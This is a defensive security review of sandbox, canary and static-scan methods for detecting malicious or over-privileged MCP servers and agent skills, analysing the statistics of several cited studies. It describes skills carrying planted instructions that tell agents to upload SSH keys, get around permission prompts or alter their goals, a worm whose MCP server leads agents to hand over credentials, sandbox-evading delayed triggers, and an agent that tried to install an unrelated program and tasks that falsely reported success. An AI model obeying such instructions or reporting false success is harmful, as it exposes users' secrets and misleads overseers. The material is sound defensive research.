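*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (March 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a toolkit whose fuzzer connects to a server and puts shell-injection and path-traversal inputs into its function arguments. While the fuzzer runs, an eBPF monitor records system calls, file access and network connections in an event log. An analyser searches the log for evidence of capabilities such as running commands or reading files. The risk score weights each capability by its severity and the analyser's confidence.

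The dynamic part flagged all nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The static part scored zero only on the seven written in JavaScript, which it couldn't analyse.

| Server | Language | Static score | Dynamic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| File workspace | Python | 29.0 | 48.5 |
| Wikipedia | Python | 15.0 | 34.2 |
| Malicious code execution | JavaScript | 0 | 65.3 |
| Secrets and personal data | JavaScript | 0 | 62.3 |
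| Two with indirect prompt injection, one with malicious tools, one with an imitated name, one with outdated packages | JavaScript | 0 | 60.7 each |

The last row gives reason to doubt the result, because five servers with different problems received exactly the same score. One problem is a name that imitates another package's, which needn't change how the server behaves when it runs. Another is outdated dependencies, and a general-purpose shell or path attack may never reach their known vulnerabilities.

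The score probably reflects mostly ordinary runtime activity. A JavaScript server reads many files when it starts, and it may also launch programs and open connections. The analyser could count all of this as risky capabilities. The five servers might also share a code template that produces the same events. If a harmless JavaScript server also scored about 60.7, only the remaining 4.6 points would reflect the code-execution flaw.

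The experiment can't settle this because it included no benign servers. The most informative control would be a repaired copy of each vulnerable server, run in the same environment with the same inputs. If the repaired copy scores as high as the original, the score doesn't reflect the flaw. A minimal JavaScript server with one function that returns a fixed sentence would show how much of the score comes from server startup. A set of ordinary servers, matched for language and function, would show how often the toolkit raises false alarms.

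The evaluation of VIPER-MCP shows how much such a control can affect the interpretation of results. Sun and colleagues also tried two rival scanners on their 130 vulnerable and 130 benign servers. MCPSafetyScanner flagged 47 of the vulnerable servers and 56 of the benign ones, while Cisco's scanner flagged 35 and 32. Neither scanner's alarms helped to tell the groups apart, but in a test on vulnerable servers alone, the 47 and 35 alarms would have counted as detections.

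mcp-sec-audit's event log may be more useful than its score to someone vetting a tool. A log entry showing that a hostile argument started the tester's marker program would prove a command injection, whatever the score.

### Planted values that reach the agent

Tan and colleagues designed SandScope to check whether data from the tool's environment, files or arguments ends up in text that the agent reads. An attacker may be able to exploit this by getting the agent to call the tool and then send the result elsewhere. The text also normally goes to the company that runs the model, which matters if the text contains a password.

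After each call, SandScope collects the text in the server's reply that an agent would probably see. It searches this text for each whole canary and for pieces from the canary's beginning, middle and end, because programs often print only part of a secret. It repeats the search after removing separators and decoding three simple encodings. A match is called a witness, and the report records where the canary came from, where it appeared and how SandScope matched it.

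A witness is good evidence because a unique canary is very unlikely to appear in a reply by chance. The absence of a witness is much weaker evidence. SandScope can't detect a secret that the tool has encrypted, compressed or summarised, and it searches only the server's output for witnesses, so a tool that reads a password and sends it straight to a third party produces none.

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on 30 small programs in Go, Python, Rust and TypeScript, for which they had set the expected results.

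| | SandScope reported a finding | SandScope reported nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding expected | 16 | 2 |
| No finding expected | 0 | 12 |

Both misses were the beacon programs that imitate malware, one written in Go and the other in Rust. SandScope was supposed to report signs of their intended network use, but their output contained none. Better text matching wouldn't fix this, because the system doesn't record the evidence it would need. If the programs did try to connect, a separate network recorder or system-call trace could have caught them.

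The detector raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but it was tested on only 12 harmless programs. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless program in five would still raise no false alarms on 12 such programs about 7% of the time. The researchers also wrote the test programs themselves, and real servers produce messier output.

In the deeper pass over published servers, SandScope found 60 witnesses in 12 of the 33 repositories that ran. These are not 60 vulnerabilities, and Tan and colleagues don't claim they are. One server's error message quoted the canary that SandScope had sent as a repository name, so the caller learned nothing new. Another server's function for inspecting environment variables returned a canary from one of them. The function worked as intended, but in real use the variable could hold an access key, so someone should decide whether an agent needs that function.

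For each witness, the tester has to decide whether the caller should have been able to obtain the value. A file reader that returns a canary from its permitted folder is working correctly, but returning one from outside that folder proves path traversal. The 60 witnesses aren't broken down by source, so it's unclear how many deserve concern. Several may also come from the same function, so the count of 12 repositories is a better guide to how common such flows are.

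### Would an observed run have caught a real flaw?

Two flaws in Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server make a useful test because both concern its main safety feature. The user gives the server a list of permitted folders, and it should refuse access to everything else.

According to Cymulate, the security company that reported both flaws, CVE-2025-53110 arose because the server accepted any path that began with the same characters as a permitted folder. If the user had allowed a folder named "work", an attacker could also list, read and write files in a neighbouring folder named "work-private". INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), the entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, classes the flaw as path traversal and rates its severity 7.3 out of 10.

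A routine observed run would probably have missed this flaw. Most testers would put the canary somewhere with an unrelated name, such as the user's home folder, and the server would correctly refuse to open it. The run catches the flaw only if the canary is in a neighbouring folder whose name starts with the permitted folder's name. The tester's analysis could also repeat the server's mistake if a script sorts recorded file accesses by how each path begins, because it would label the read of the canary as permitted.

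This flaw was easier to find by reading the code than by observing the tool run. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, a post on a security research blog, describes finding the faulty comparison during a quick review of the public source. An observed run with a well-placed canary could then have confirmed that the mistake exposed real files.

The other flaw, CVE-2025-53109, involved symbolic links, file-system entries that point to another file or folder. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, explains that a link inside a permitted folder could give access to files outside it. Cymulate found that an attacker could use this to read and change critical files, and eventually to run code.

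To catch this in a sandbox, the tester has to create such a link before the run and point it at a canary. The server's reply would then contain the canary. The system-call log might not reveal the problem, because it can show the link's name inside the permitted folder without showing where the link leads. ToFu therefore finds the real location of both the opened file and the permitted folder before comparing them. A tester who reads logs by hand needs to do the same.

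The advice in both databases is to upgrade to version 0.6.4 or 2025.7.01. A tester can check the test itself by running the same hostile calls against an older, vulnerable version and a repaired one. If the vulnerable version doesn't leak the canary, the test is faulty, and a clean result from another file server means little until the tester fixes the test.

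## How well observed runs identify malicious tools

A tester can prove that a bug is exploitable by repeating the attack, but malice is harder to prove because a legitimate tool with an unusual job can produce the same events as a malicious one. Recall and precision measure how well a method tells the two apart. Recall is the share of malicious tools that the method flags, and precision is the share of flagged tools that are malicious. The most detailed measurements come from skills and may not hold for MCP servers.

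### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu and colleagues collected their 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two community registries that index skills on GitHub. They first scanned each skill's text and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects access keys. GPT-5.2 also read the written instructions, because a harmful instruction can take too many forms for fixed patterns to catch. The scan selected 4,287 candidates, all of which the researchers ran in Docker containers with fake credentials. They captured network traffic with tcpdump, traced system calls and audited file changes.

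Each candidate ran three to five times. The researchers started it in the ways its documentation described, and also had GPT-5.2 write typical, unusual and hostile requests for it. A skill went to human reviewers if the record contained at least one of four indicators:

- fake credentials sent to an outside address
- a connection to an undocumented domain, or an unexpected transfer of data
- decoded code that revealed a hidden function
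- unexpected use of administrator rights

This left 762 skills. Two of the researchers reviewed each one independently and rated their confidence from one (uncertain) to three (definite). They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both gave it at least a two.

| Stage | Skills | Share confirmed as malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 3.7% |
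| Triggered a runtime indicator | 762 | 21% |
| Confirmed by both reviewers | 157 | 100% |

Filtering by runtime indicators made the share of malicious skills more than five times as high, but reviewers did not confirm about four in five of the remaining skills as malicious. Most of the 605 unconfirmed skills were legitimate tools for security work or for diagnosing problems on a developer's machine. A smaller number contained dormant or unfinished code that did nothing malicious during the run, so an unconfirmed skill is not always harmless.

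The reviewers needed more evidence, such as network captures of credentials leaving the container, to agree on nine disputed skills, which is a good reason to keep the full recording and not just the list of alarms. The paper reports 94.5% initial agreement, which would mean about 42 disputes among 762 skills rather than nine, so the percentage may describe a smaller group.

The registries later removed all 157 skills. This supports the verdicts, although a registry has little reason to keep a skill that researchers have reported as malware. A single publisher produced 85 of the skills from one template, so a detector that recognised this template would find more than half of the set.

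### Where the 99.6% precision comes from

The same paper reports 99.6% precision for its combined static and dynamic pipeline in a separate test on 300 skills, half of them malicious.

The researchers drew the 150 malicious skills from the 157 that the pipeline had confirmed. They drew the 150 benign ones from the 94,093 skills that had matched no suspicious pattern, and replaced 12 that they disagreed about. The credential managers and penetration-testing tools that caused most of the unconfirmed alarms had all matched a pattern, so none could be in the benign group. The test therefore shows that the pipeline rarely confuses a known malicious skill with an unremarkable one. The 21% is a better guide to how often a suspicious-looking skill with a runtime indicator is malicious.

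The 99.6% is also slightly higher than the paper's other figures allow, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The researchers tested the skills in five groups of 60 and report an average of 0.6 false positives per group. With about 30 malicious skills in each group, precision would be at most 30 out of 30.6, or 98%.

The paper also describes its result as a 90-fold improvement over Cisco's static Skill Scanner. It estimates the scanner's precision at 1.1% at most, assuming the scanner caught every malicious skill. In a test set that is half malicious, a scanner that caught every malicious skill would have a precision of at least 50%, even if it flagged everything. The 1.1% must therefore come from a collection in which malicious skills are much rarer, so the 90-fold figure reflects differences in both the collections and the methods.

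### The same reasoning model with different evidence

In November 2026, *The Devil Wears Markdown* reported a more direct test of what a run adds. The researchers assembled 700 skills, used 560 to develop their system and kept 140 for the final test, 80 malicious and 60 benign. A group of language-model agents led by Qwen3.5 122B judged each test skill under four conditions: with the skill's files alone, with the files and findings from a static scan, with the files and evidence from a sandbox run, and with all three.

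The researchers summarise each condition with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. It equals twice their product divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high.

| Evidence | F1 | Precision | Recall | Benign skills flagged (of 60) | Malicious skills missed (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill content alone | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 21 | 26 |
| Content and static findings | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 3 | 52 |
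| Content and runtime evidence | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 5 | 17 |
| All three | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 5 | 12 |

Runtime evidence reduced both false alarms and missed malicious skills. Static findings also reduced false alarms but doubled the number of missed malicious skills, possibly because the static rules came from general malware scanners rather than tools designed for skills. The model may have taken a scan with no serious findings as a sign that the skill was safe, though the researchers did not test this.

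Adding static findings to the runtime evidence caught five more malicious skills and missed none that the runtime evidence alone had caught. This could be chance. If the static findings made no real difference, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, and all five would go the same way about 6% of the time. The researchers also did not repeat the sandbox runs or the reasoning to see how much the verdicts vary.

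The comparison keeps the judging model the same, but the runtime evidence includes notes by Claude Opus 4.8, the agent in the sandbox, on what it skipped as unsafe. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a second model having read the skill, rather than from the recorded system calls and packets. The researchers could separate the two effects by giving the judge Claude's notes without the recordings, and then the recordings without the notes.

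The benign labels are also uncertain. Of the 300 benign skills in the full collection, 200 came from a curated public list that the researchers did not check for malicious behaviour. Some of the five false alarms could therefore be correct detections.

### Scoring acts, refusals and descriptions

If a skill's instructions tell the agent to upload the user's SSH key, the scoring system in *The Devil Wears Markdown* treats the evidence differently depending on what happened.

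If the system-call or network record shows the upload, the system counts it as an observed act. If the agent refused, the system counts the act as blocked and looks for the instruction in the skill's own files. A refusal alone doesn't prove that the skill contains a harmful instruction, but a refusal plus a matching line in SKILL.md is strong evidence of intent. The weakest evidence is a description, such as the agent's remark that a skill might steal credentials, with no matching line in the skill's files. A skill that teaches computer security could prompt many such remarks.

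Each suspicious pattern starts with 40, 70 or 100 points for low, medium or high severity. The system multiplies this number by a factor for the quality of the evidence:

| Evidence | Factor | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A remark with no source in the skill | 0.45 | At most 25 |
| An intention traced to the skill's files | 0.70 | None |
| A dangerous instruction traced to the skill and blocked | 0.85 | At least 85 |
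| An observed act | 1.00 | None |
| An observed act that several independent records confirm | 1.15 | None |

It then combines the patterns as follows:

```
score = min(100, strongest pattern + 0.1 × sum of the others + bonus)
```

The bonus is 0, 5, 10 or 15 points, depending on how many independent groups of evidence point to the skill. The system gives no bonus if it has already observed a malicious act. A skill that scores 35 or more counts as malicious.

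In an invented example, a document converter produces three patterns. The agent blocks an instruction in SKILL.md to upload an SSH key, which has high severity and scores 100 × 0.85 = 85. Another instruction in the file, to get around permission prompts, has medium severity and scores 70 × 0.70 = 49. The agent also remarks that the skill resembles malware, which has low severity and scores 40 × 0.45 = 18. With a bonus of 5, the total is 85 + 0.1 × (49 + 18) + 5 = 96.7.

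The remark alone would give the skill a score of 18, well below the threshold. The instruction about permission prompts would by itself score 49, above the threshold, although nothing harmful had happened in the sandbox. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the skill misbehaved, so anyone using the score to approve or reject a tool needs to check what type of evidence produced it.

The score is not a probability, so 96.7 doesn't mean a 97% chance that the tool is malicious. The researchers chose the factors and limits while developing the system and did not test how the results change with other values.

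The reasoning model can override a low score, as it did with research-lookup, one of the five benign skills it flagged. The skill's runtime score was 27.5, which two weak patterns capped at 25 would produce, but the final verdict was malicious, with a score of 92. The report first described the skill's installation command as a harmless part of its setup, then listed the same command as remote code execution. It also classified sending an API key to the service that needed it as data theft. A human reviewer could probably have corrected both mistakes by checking the two destinations.

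### Why most alarms in a registry would be false

Malicious skills made up 57% of the test set but are far rarer in a registry. Suppose a registry used the full system on 100,000 skills, of which 0.16% were malicious, as in Liu and colleagues' collection. With a recall of 0.85, the system would catch 136 of the 160 malicious skills. It flagged 5 of the 60 benign test skills, and at that rate it would also flag about 8,320 of the registry's 99,840 benign skills. Of the 8,456 alarms, 136 would be correct, or 1.6%.

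The result depends mainly on how common malicious skills are in the group being tested. The following table applies the same recall and false-alarm rate to different groups:

| Group of skills | Malicious share | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 57% | 93% |
| Liu and colleagues' candidates | 3.7% | 28% |
| Liu and colleagues' whole collection | 0.16% | 1.6% |

The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on only 60 benign skills. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 18%. Across the whole collection, 4% of alarms would be correct at the lower rate and less than 1% at the higher rate. For half the alarms in the collection to be correct, the system could flag only about one benign skill in 730, a rate too low to verify with 60 examples.

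Scanning first helps because it removes most of the benign skills before the run. But it removes the ones that are easy to recognise as benign, and the rest are more likely to look suspicious in the sandbox too. Liu and colleagues' runtime indicators flagged 605 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. If all of those candidates were benign, the false positive rate was 15%, compared with 8% in the later test. The 28% in the table is therefore probably optimistic.

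The 0.16% is a lower bound. Of the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, the researchers ran only the small sample they used as benign examples in the precision test. They also reviewed a sample of unconfirmed candidates and mostly found dormant triggers that had not fired within the 60-second limit. If the true share were ten times higher, about 14% of alarms would be correct.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) provides another figure from ClawHub, the public registry for the OpenClaw agent. In a snapshot from 31 May, the registry's automated review had labelled 206 of 67,453 skills (0.31%) as malicious. At that rate, about 3% of alarms would be correct. However, a language model produced almost all of these labels, and the paper does not present them as an estimate of how common malicious skills are.

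Their data also show how much the selection of skills for a sandbox run depends on the scanner used. Three scanners had examined every skill: VirusTotal, which checks files with dozens of antivirus engines; a set of static rules; and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and permissions. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and just 468 were flagged by all three. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 skills labelled malicious, but SkillSpector had flagged only 14, so running only the skills that SkillSpector flagged would leave most of the 206 untested.

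A detector with low recall can still raise more reliable alarms than one with higher recall. Guo and colleagues found that VirusTotal caught only 21.6% of the 3,944 malicious skills in their benchmark, MalSkillBench, but flagged 4 of 4,000 benign ones. If 0.16% of skills were malicious, about 26% of its alarms would be correct. However, the benign skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal, so VirusTotal's false-alarm rate on unscreened skills is probably higher.

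Someone vetting a single tool has time to investigate an alarm, but a registry may have thousands to get through. A tool from a stranger's unsolicited message is also more likely to be malicious than one a colleague has maintained for years. The type of alarm matters too, because many benign tools connect to an undocumented domain but few would send a planted SSH key there.

### Which attacks leave traces

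The 85% recall used in these calculations may be too high, partly because of how researchers collected the malicious test skills. *The Devil Wears Markdown* took half of the malicious skills in its full collection from MalSkillBench, where 81% of the malicious skills are generated samples that had to pass a sandbox check.

Guo and colleagues had a language model build these samples from examples of real attacks and harmless skills. If the intended attack did not show up within six minutes, the model received an explanation and could rewrite the skill up to three times. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 eventually passed.

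| How the skill attacks | Candidates that passed |
|---|---|
| Injected code | 94.5% |
| Instructions and code working together | 91.9% |
| Injected instructions, all types | 75.8% |
| – asking the agent to act on the computer | 88.2% |
| – changing the agent's role, goals or answers | 72.0% |

These percentages measure how often the generated attacks passed the check, not how often a detector caught them. They help explain which attacks an observed run can reveal. Code that opens a reverse shell or reads a password file has to make system calls. Successful code attacks matched a median of seven expected signs, such as a particular connection, command or file access, and attacks that combined code with instructions matched a median of six.

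For attacks made only of instructions, the researchers examined the agent's written answer instead. Most of these attacks passed because a second language model judged that the agent had either changed its behaviour or recognised and refused the attack. Refusals counted as passes, so the share of agents that obeyed was probably below 75.8%.

The paper attributes this difference to instruction attacks leaving no trace in system calls. This is true when an instruction only makes the agent give a biased answer or reveal its hidden instructions. But if an agent obeys an instruction to upload a file, it has to open the file and a connection, just as a script would. An observed run can record that upload, but it is harder to show that the instruction came from the skill rather than the user.

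Hiding an instruction made it less reliable. When the whole skill served as cover for the attack, 89.7% of the instruction attacks passed, compared with 62.5% when the instruction was in comments, invisible characters or similar hiding places. An attacker who hides an instruction from human readers may also hide it from the agent, so the text may still contain a malicious instruction even if nothing happens during a run.

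Few known malicious skills appear to change an agent's goals or answers. Guo and colleagues found 12 such cases among 703 malicious skills collected from public sources, but two accounts had published 81% of the 703. Liu and colleagues would have tended to miss such attacks, because their reviewers saw only skills with a runtime indicator. The true share could therefore be higher than in either collection.

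Some skills steer coding agents into choosing an attacker's package. *Trust Me, Import This* reports that the skill scanners and language-model auditors it tested had difficulty detecting these skills.

MalSkillBench's admission rule favours dynamic detection. A generated skill that detected the container and did nothing malicious, or waited until the next day to act, would normally fail the check and be left out of the benchmark. Detectors that run skills are therefore tested largely on attacks already observed in a similar environment. Liu and colleagues' confirmed set has the same bias. A fairer test would include malicious skills that victims or code reviewers had found, even if they did nothing in a sandbox.

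### When a reader chooses what to run

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, used the sandbox for a narrower purpose. They took 100 skills from ClawHub, 78 confirmed malicious and 22 benign. A language model first read each skill and scored its risks. It flagged all 78 malicious skills and none of the benign ones.

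The researchers ran only ten skills in the sandbox. To qualify, a skill had to be flagged by both the language model and one of the marketplace's own scanners. The researchers called a skill malicious rather than suspicious only when the logs showed harmful behaviour that they could trace to it, and six of the ten met this standard. The other 72 flagged skills remained suspicious, including 68 that the researchers never ran.

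The perfect detection result therefore comes entirely from reading. The sandbox could confirm some of the reader's alarms but could not find anything the reader had missed. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, by contrast, every test skill ran, and adding runtime evidence reduced missed malicious skills from 26 to 17.

The reading result also depends heavily on the model. Hossain and colleagues tried four models on the same collection, and the share of skills in which a model found a vulnerability ranged from 35% to 95%. A model that flagged 95% of these 100 skills would have to flag at least 17 of the 22 benign ones.

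The distinction between malicious and flawed skills is also unclear. One of the paper's main cases is xiaohongshu_mcp, a skill for a Chinese social network. The researchers describe it as a memory-poisoning risk because it saves a user's text without checking it. After a hostile request in the sandbox, the agent used the skill to schedule ten jobs that would each run every minute. This is serious, but it looks more like an exploitable bug in a legitimate tool than an attack by the tool's author.

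A skill called update shows more clearly what a run can add. It claimed to check for new versions of other skills, and scanners had flagged it for referring to unverified downloads. Running it showed what the agent would try to install. When the researchers asked for a routine version check, the agent made at least 22 tool calls over about 30 minutes and tried to install a trading program unrelated to the request. The installation failed because the agent lacked administrator rights, but the agent kept working for another seven minutes.

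The logs also showed that all ten test tasks for a skill called browser-use reported success, even though the program it needed was missing and the shell returned exit status 127. A study that counted these reports as completed runs would have wrongly recorded ten clean results.

A registry that uses a language model to choose which skills to run in the sandbox should also run a random sample of the skills the model labels safe. Otherwise, the sandbox results can't show how many malicious skills the model misses.

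## Delayed and conditional behaviour

Even a registry that ran every skill would miss some attacks, because hidden behaviour often starts only when triggered, for example by a date, a certain file or an outside command. If the trigger doesn't occur during the run, a malicious tool can leave the same record as a harmless one. A short run may still capture the preparations, such as a new scheduled job or a process that keeps running after the tool exits.

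### Triggers and the traces they leave

| Trigger | Would one short run show the harmful act? | Preparation that the run may show |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time or a date | Only if the moment falls within the run | A long sleep, a scheduled job, a surviving process |
| Number of calls | Only if the tester makes enough calls | A stored counter that changes with each call |
| Particular input | Only if the tester sends that input | Often nothing |
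| Real credentials or user files | Only if the planted data pass for real | Searches for files or programs that the tool doesn't need |
| Signs of a sandbox | Only if the environment passes for a real one | Checks of hardware, host name or running programs |
| Command from a remote server | Only if the command arrives during the run | Regular check-ins with the same address |

*Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) gives the example of Michelangelo, a virus that delivered its payload only on 6 March. On Linux, a date check like this may not appear in a system-call trace, because a program can normally read the clock without making a system call. Waiting is easier to detect, because a program has to make a system call to sleep and has to write a file to add a scheduled job.

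A particular request can also be the trigger. Liu and colleagues quote a skill that contains an instruction to display a link to an outside server, with the password in the address, only when the agent removes a password. A tester who never asks the agent to remove a password will record nothing wrong. Two other skills in their collection stay dormant until they receive a codeword through the agent's hooks, and a tester is unlikely to guess it.

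Some malware looks for its target before doing anything else. *Does Every Second Count?* (Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues, 2021) describes Blackmoon, a banking program that ended quickly in the sandbox because none of the programs it attacks was running. The Kriz virus, another example from Moser and colleagues, looked for a particular file in the system folder. If the file was missing, Kriz copied itself there and exited. It ran its harmful code only if the file was present. Every run from a clean image would therefore have shown only the copying and the exit, but a second run from the changed disk could have exposed the harmful code.

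Malware that detects a sandbox doesn't always exit. *Duping the machine* (2015) describes Andromeda, a bot that checked for signs of virtualisation and analysis software and often changed its behaviour when it found them. Decoy behaviour is harder to notice than an early exit because the sandbox still records plausible activity. Many real servers also run in virtual machines or containers, so a tool that stays inactive in them misses some of its intended victims. Küchler and colleagues cite a 2014 Symantec study in which only 18% of malware samples would not run in a virtual machine.

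Remote commands give the attacker the most control, because the attacker can wait until the tool has passed its review before sending the first one. The tool's check-ins for commands are often visible, though. Küchler and colleagues found that 22% of the samples still running after 15 minutes had been contacting remote servers throughout.

An attacker can also combine conditions. Liu and colleagues found that a skill called Stealth Ops downloads a second payload only if it has administrator rights, the machine is named like a production server, and it is outside working hours. Most test containers would fail at least one of these checks.

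### A worm that waited for two days

In February 2026, the security company Socket reported a set of malicious npm packages known as SANDWORM_MODE. The packages had names close to those of popular ones such as claude-code and supports-color (Raj, 2026). The malicious code was a worm, which spread itself through stolen npm and GitHub credentials.

Kodem Security's *SANDWORM_MODE* describes an attack in two stages. The first starts as soon as a program imports the malicious package. It collects npm and GitHub tokens, secrets from environment variables and cryptocurrency keys, and sends the cryptocurrency keys to the attacker immediately. The code then checks how much time has passed, and decrypts and runs the second stage only after 48 hours plus an extra delay of up to 48 hours that depends on the machine. Field Effect, another security company, also puts the total delay at 48 to 96 hours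 and says it is meant to outlast short sandbox runs.

The delay hid the part that matters most to users of AI agents. SC Media reports that the second stage adds a malicious MCP server whose instructions lead the agent to hand over credentials without telling the user. According to SecurityWeek, the targets included Claude Code, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf. A tester who compared the disk before and after a ten-minute run would have found no new MCP server. On a developer's machine, it would have appeared two to four days later.

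Even so, a short run could have caught the attack, because its first stage runs without delay. The trace would have shown the package opening files that hold tokens, which a library for coloured terminal text has no need to do. It would probably have shown an upload too, if the tester had planted a fake cryptocurrency key. A sandbox with only fake SSH keys and npm tokens might have recorded the search but no transfer.

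If the code found signs of a continuous integration (CI) system, a server that automatically builds and tests software, it skipped the delay and ran the second stage immediately. The attacker probably chose this because a CI job lasts minutes and often has access to valuable secrets. A sandbox configured to look like a CI job would therefore have exposed the whole attack in one short run, while one that carefully imitated a developer's laptop would have had to run for up to four days.

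### What 385 dormant skills would mean

Liu and colleagues tried to estimate how many malicious skills their runs had missed. Two researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates by hand and sorted them into three groups.

| Group | Share | Skills in the sample | Same share of all 4,130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant triggers that did not activate within 60 seconds | 93.2% | 385 | about 3,850 |
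| Legitimate security tools | 4.9% | 20 | about 200 |
| Missed attacks that needed several sessions | 1.9% | 8 | about 80 |

If every dormant trigger were malicious, the full collection would contain about 4,080 malicious skills (4.2%) rather than 157 (0.16%). The static scan that selected the candidates would then have been right about 95% of them, yet the paper's reason for running skills is that static analysis can't reliably distinguish malicious ones from benign ones.

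The estimate also conflicts with another result in the same paper. Liu and colleagues describe most of the 605 unconfirmed skills with a runtime indicator as benign. That is at least 303 skills, but the sample implies only about 200 legitimate tools among all 4,130 candidates. Sampling error could only just explain the gap, and only if none of the other 3,525 candidates were legitimate.

That is hard to believe given what the scan looked for. The scan's patterns, in the simplified form the paper prints, match any hidden comment in a skill's instructions, any use of sudo and any script that reads an environment variable with "key" or "token" in its name. Many ordinary skills contain at least one of these.

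The paper's main text refers to "dormant triggers", while an appendix calls the same group "dormant malware". The appendix mentions time delays, conditions such as a production host name, and data that persists between sessions. Neither the main text nor the appendix explains how the reviewers decided that a condition guarded something harmful, and the paper doesn't count each type of condition separately. Another appendix describes the number of dormant threats among the 4,130 as unknown. Liu and colleagues reported only the 157 confirmed skills to the registries, which suggests that they did not consider the rest proven malware.

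The reviewers may have counted any suspicious-looking code that had not run. In that case, the 93.2% mostly measures how little of a skill a 60-second run exercises. The two reviewers agreed closely, but they could have agreed that code was dormant without establishing that it was malicious.

These readings give very different estimates of how well the runs worked. If the multi-session attacks were the only malicious candidates missed, the runs and reviews caught 157 of about 235, or 67%. Because the sample contained only eight such attacks, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 80%. If all the dormant skills were malicious too, the runs caught 4%. Repeating the runs for the 385 dormant skills, with each condition satisfied, would show which estimate is closer.

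It's also unclear how well the sandbox was disguised. The paper says its countermeasures against sandbox detection are described in an appendix, but that appendix lists only the recorders, the network setting, the fake keys and the time limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could recognise the Docker container and suppress the attack.

### What repeated calls can reveal

Calling a tool more often seems an obvious way to catch rare behaviour, and for random behaviour the benefit is easy to calculate. Suppose a tool misbehaves on a share *p* of its calls, independently each time. The chance that one call is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* calls are all clean is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of seeing at least one bad call is therefore:

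```
chance of detection = 1 - (1 - p)^n

calls needed for a 95% chance = ln(0.05) / ln(1 - p), rounded up
```

| Share of calls that misbehave | Chance that five calls reveal it | Calls needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 |

Liu and colleagues ran each skill three to five times, which is enough to detect behaviour that occurs on most runs but not rare behaviour. After five clean calls, a tester can be 95% confident only that the tool misbehaves on at most 45% of calls. After 299 clean calls, that limit falls to 1%.

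The calculation assumes that each call is independent and equally likely to trigger the behaviour. This is roughly true of some faults in non-malicious software, such as a bug that appears only when two operations overlap, and of an agent that follows a malicious instruction only some of the time. In the AgentSpy tests, the agent carried out the planted attack in 18 of 25 runs. If that rate held for every attack, two runs would reveal an attack 92% of the time. Each run should be a new session, because an agent that has refused once may refuse again after reading its earlier answer.

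An attacker can give a tool a trigger, a condition that is absent during testing and present later. The share of bad calls is then zero in the sandbox and may be 100% on the user's machine. Running more calls under the same conditions won't expose the behaviour.

Malicious code can also combine chance with a deliberate trigger. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes packages from NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform. After certain dates in 2027 and 2028, each database query has a 20% chance of ending the program that uses the packages. Ten queries would expose the sabotage 89% of the time after the trigger date, but no number of queries would expose it earlier. The attacker published the packages in 2023 and 2024, so the random crashes would have started years after anyone tested the packages, and developers could easily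 have mistaken the crashes for an ordinary bug.

### Longer runs

The simplest countermeasure to delayed behaviour is to keep the sandbox running longer, but services that scan malware in bulk have usually kept runs short. Küchler and colleagues sent out a harmless program that reported back at regular intervals, and 32 sandboxes ran it. None ran it for more than four minutes at a time, and some stopped it after 30 seconds.

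To find out what such short runs miss, Küchler and colleagues ran 100,000 Windows programs, 86% of them malicious, for up to 15 minutes each. They recorded system calls and basic blocks, which are stretches of code with no branches inside them. Most programs either ended within two minutes or ran for more than ten. The first two minutes accounted for 98% of the basic blocks that ran, and a malware classifier did no better with ten minutes of data than with one or two. The researchers therefore recommended two minutes for most purposes.

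That advice suited services sorting large numbers of Windows files in 2019 and 2020, but it is weak support for using a short run to decide whether to trust a single tool. The 98% is a share of the code that ran within 15 minutes, so it leaves out any code that would have started on the second day. A single run typically executed only 10% to 40% of a program's code. The researchers had also removed about a tenth of the samples for showing too little activity, and some of those may have detected the sandbox.

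Network behaviour takes longer to appear. Küchler and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Rossow and colleagues ran malware for up to an hour. The malware contacted only 23.6% of its endpoints in the first five minutes.

Whether a long wait is practical depends on how many tools there are. Running each of Liu and colleagues' 4,287 candidates for 96 hours, long enough for SANDWORM_MODE's delay to pass, would take more than 410,000 machine-hours, compared with 71 for one 60-second run each. For a single high-risk tool, four days on a small virtual machine cost little, and the main drawback is the delay in approval. The tester should also keep using the tool during those days, because a package that checks the time only when a program imports it won't do anything on an idle machine.

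### Changing the clock and skipping sleeps

A tester can avoid some of the waiting by setting the sandbox's clock forward. This takes little effort, but the tester has to choose the right date. In the code that Moser and colleagues print, the Blaster worm attacked other machines only after the 15th of the month, from August to December. A tester who moved the clock from January to 1 September would have seen no attack, because the day was too early in the month. It is therefore better to test several dates and times, spread across months, weekdays and hours, than one date far in the future.

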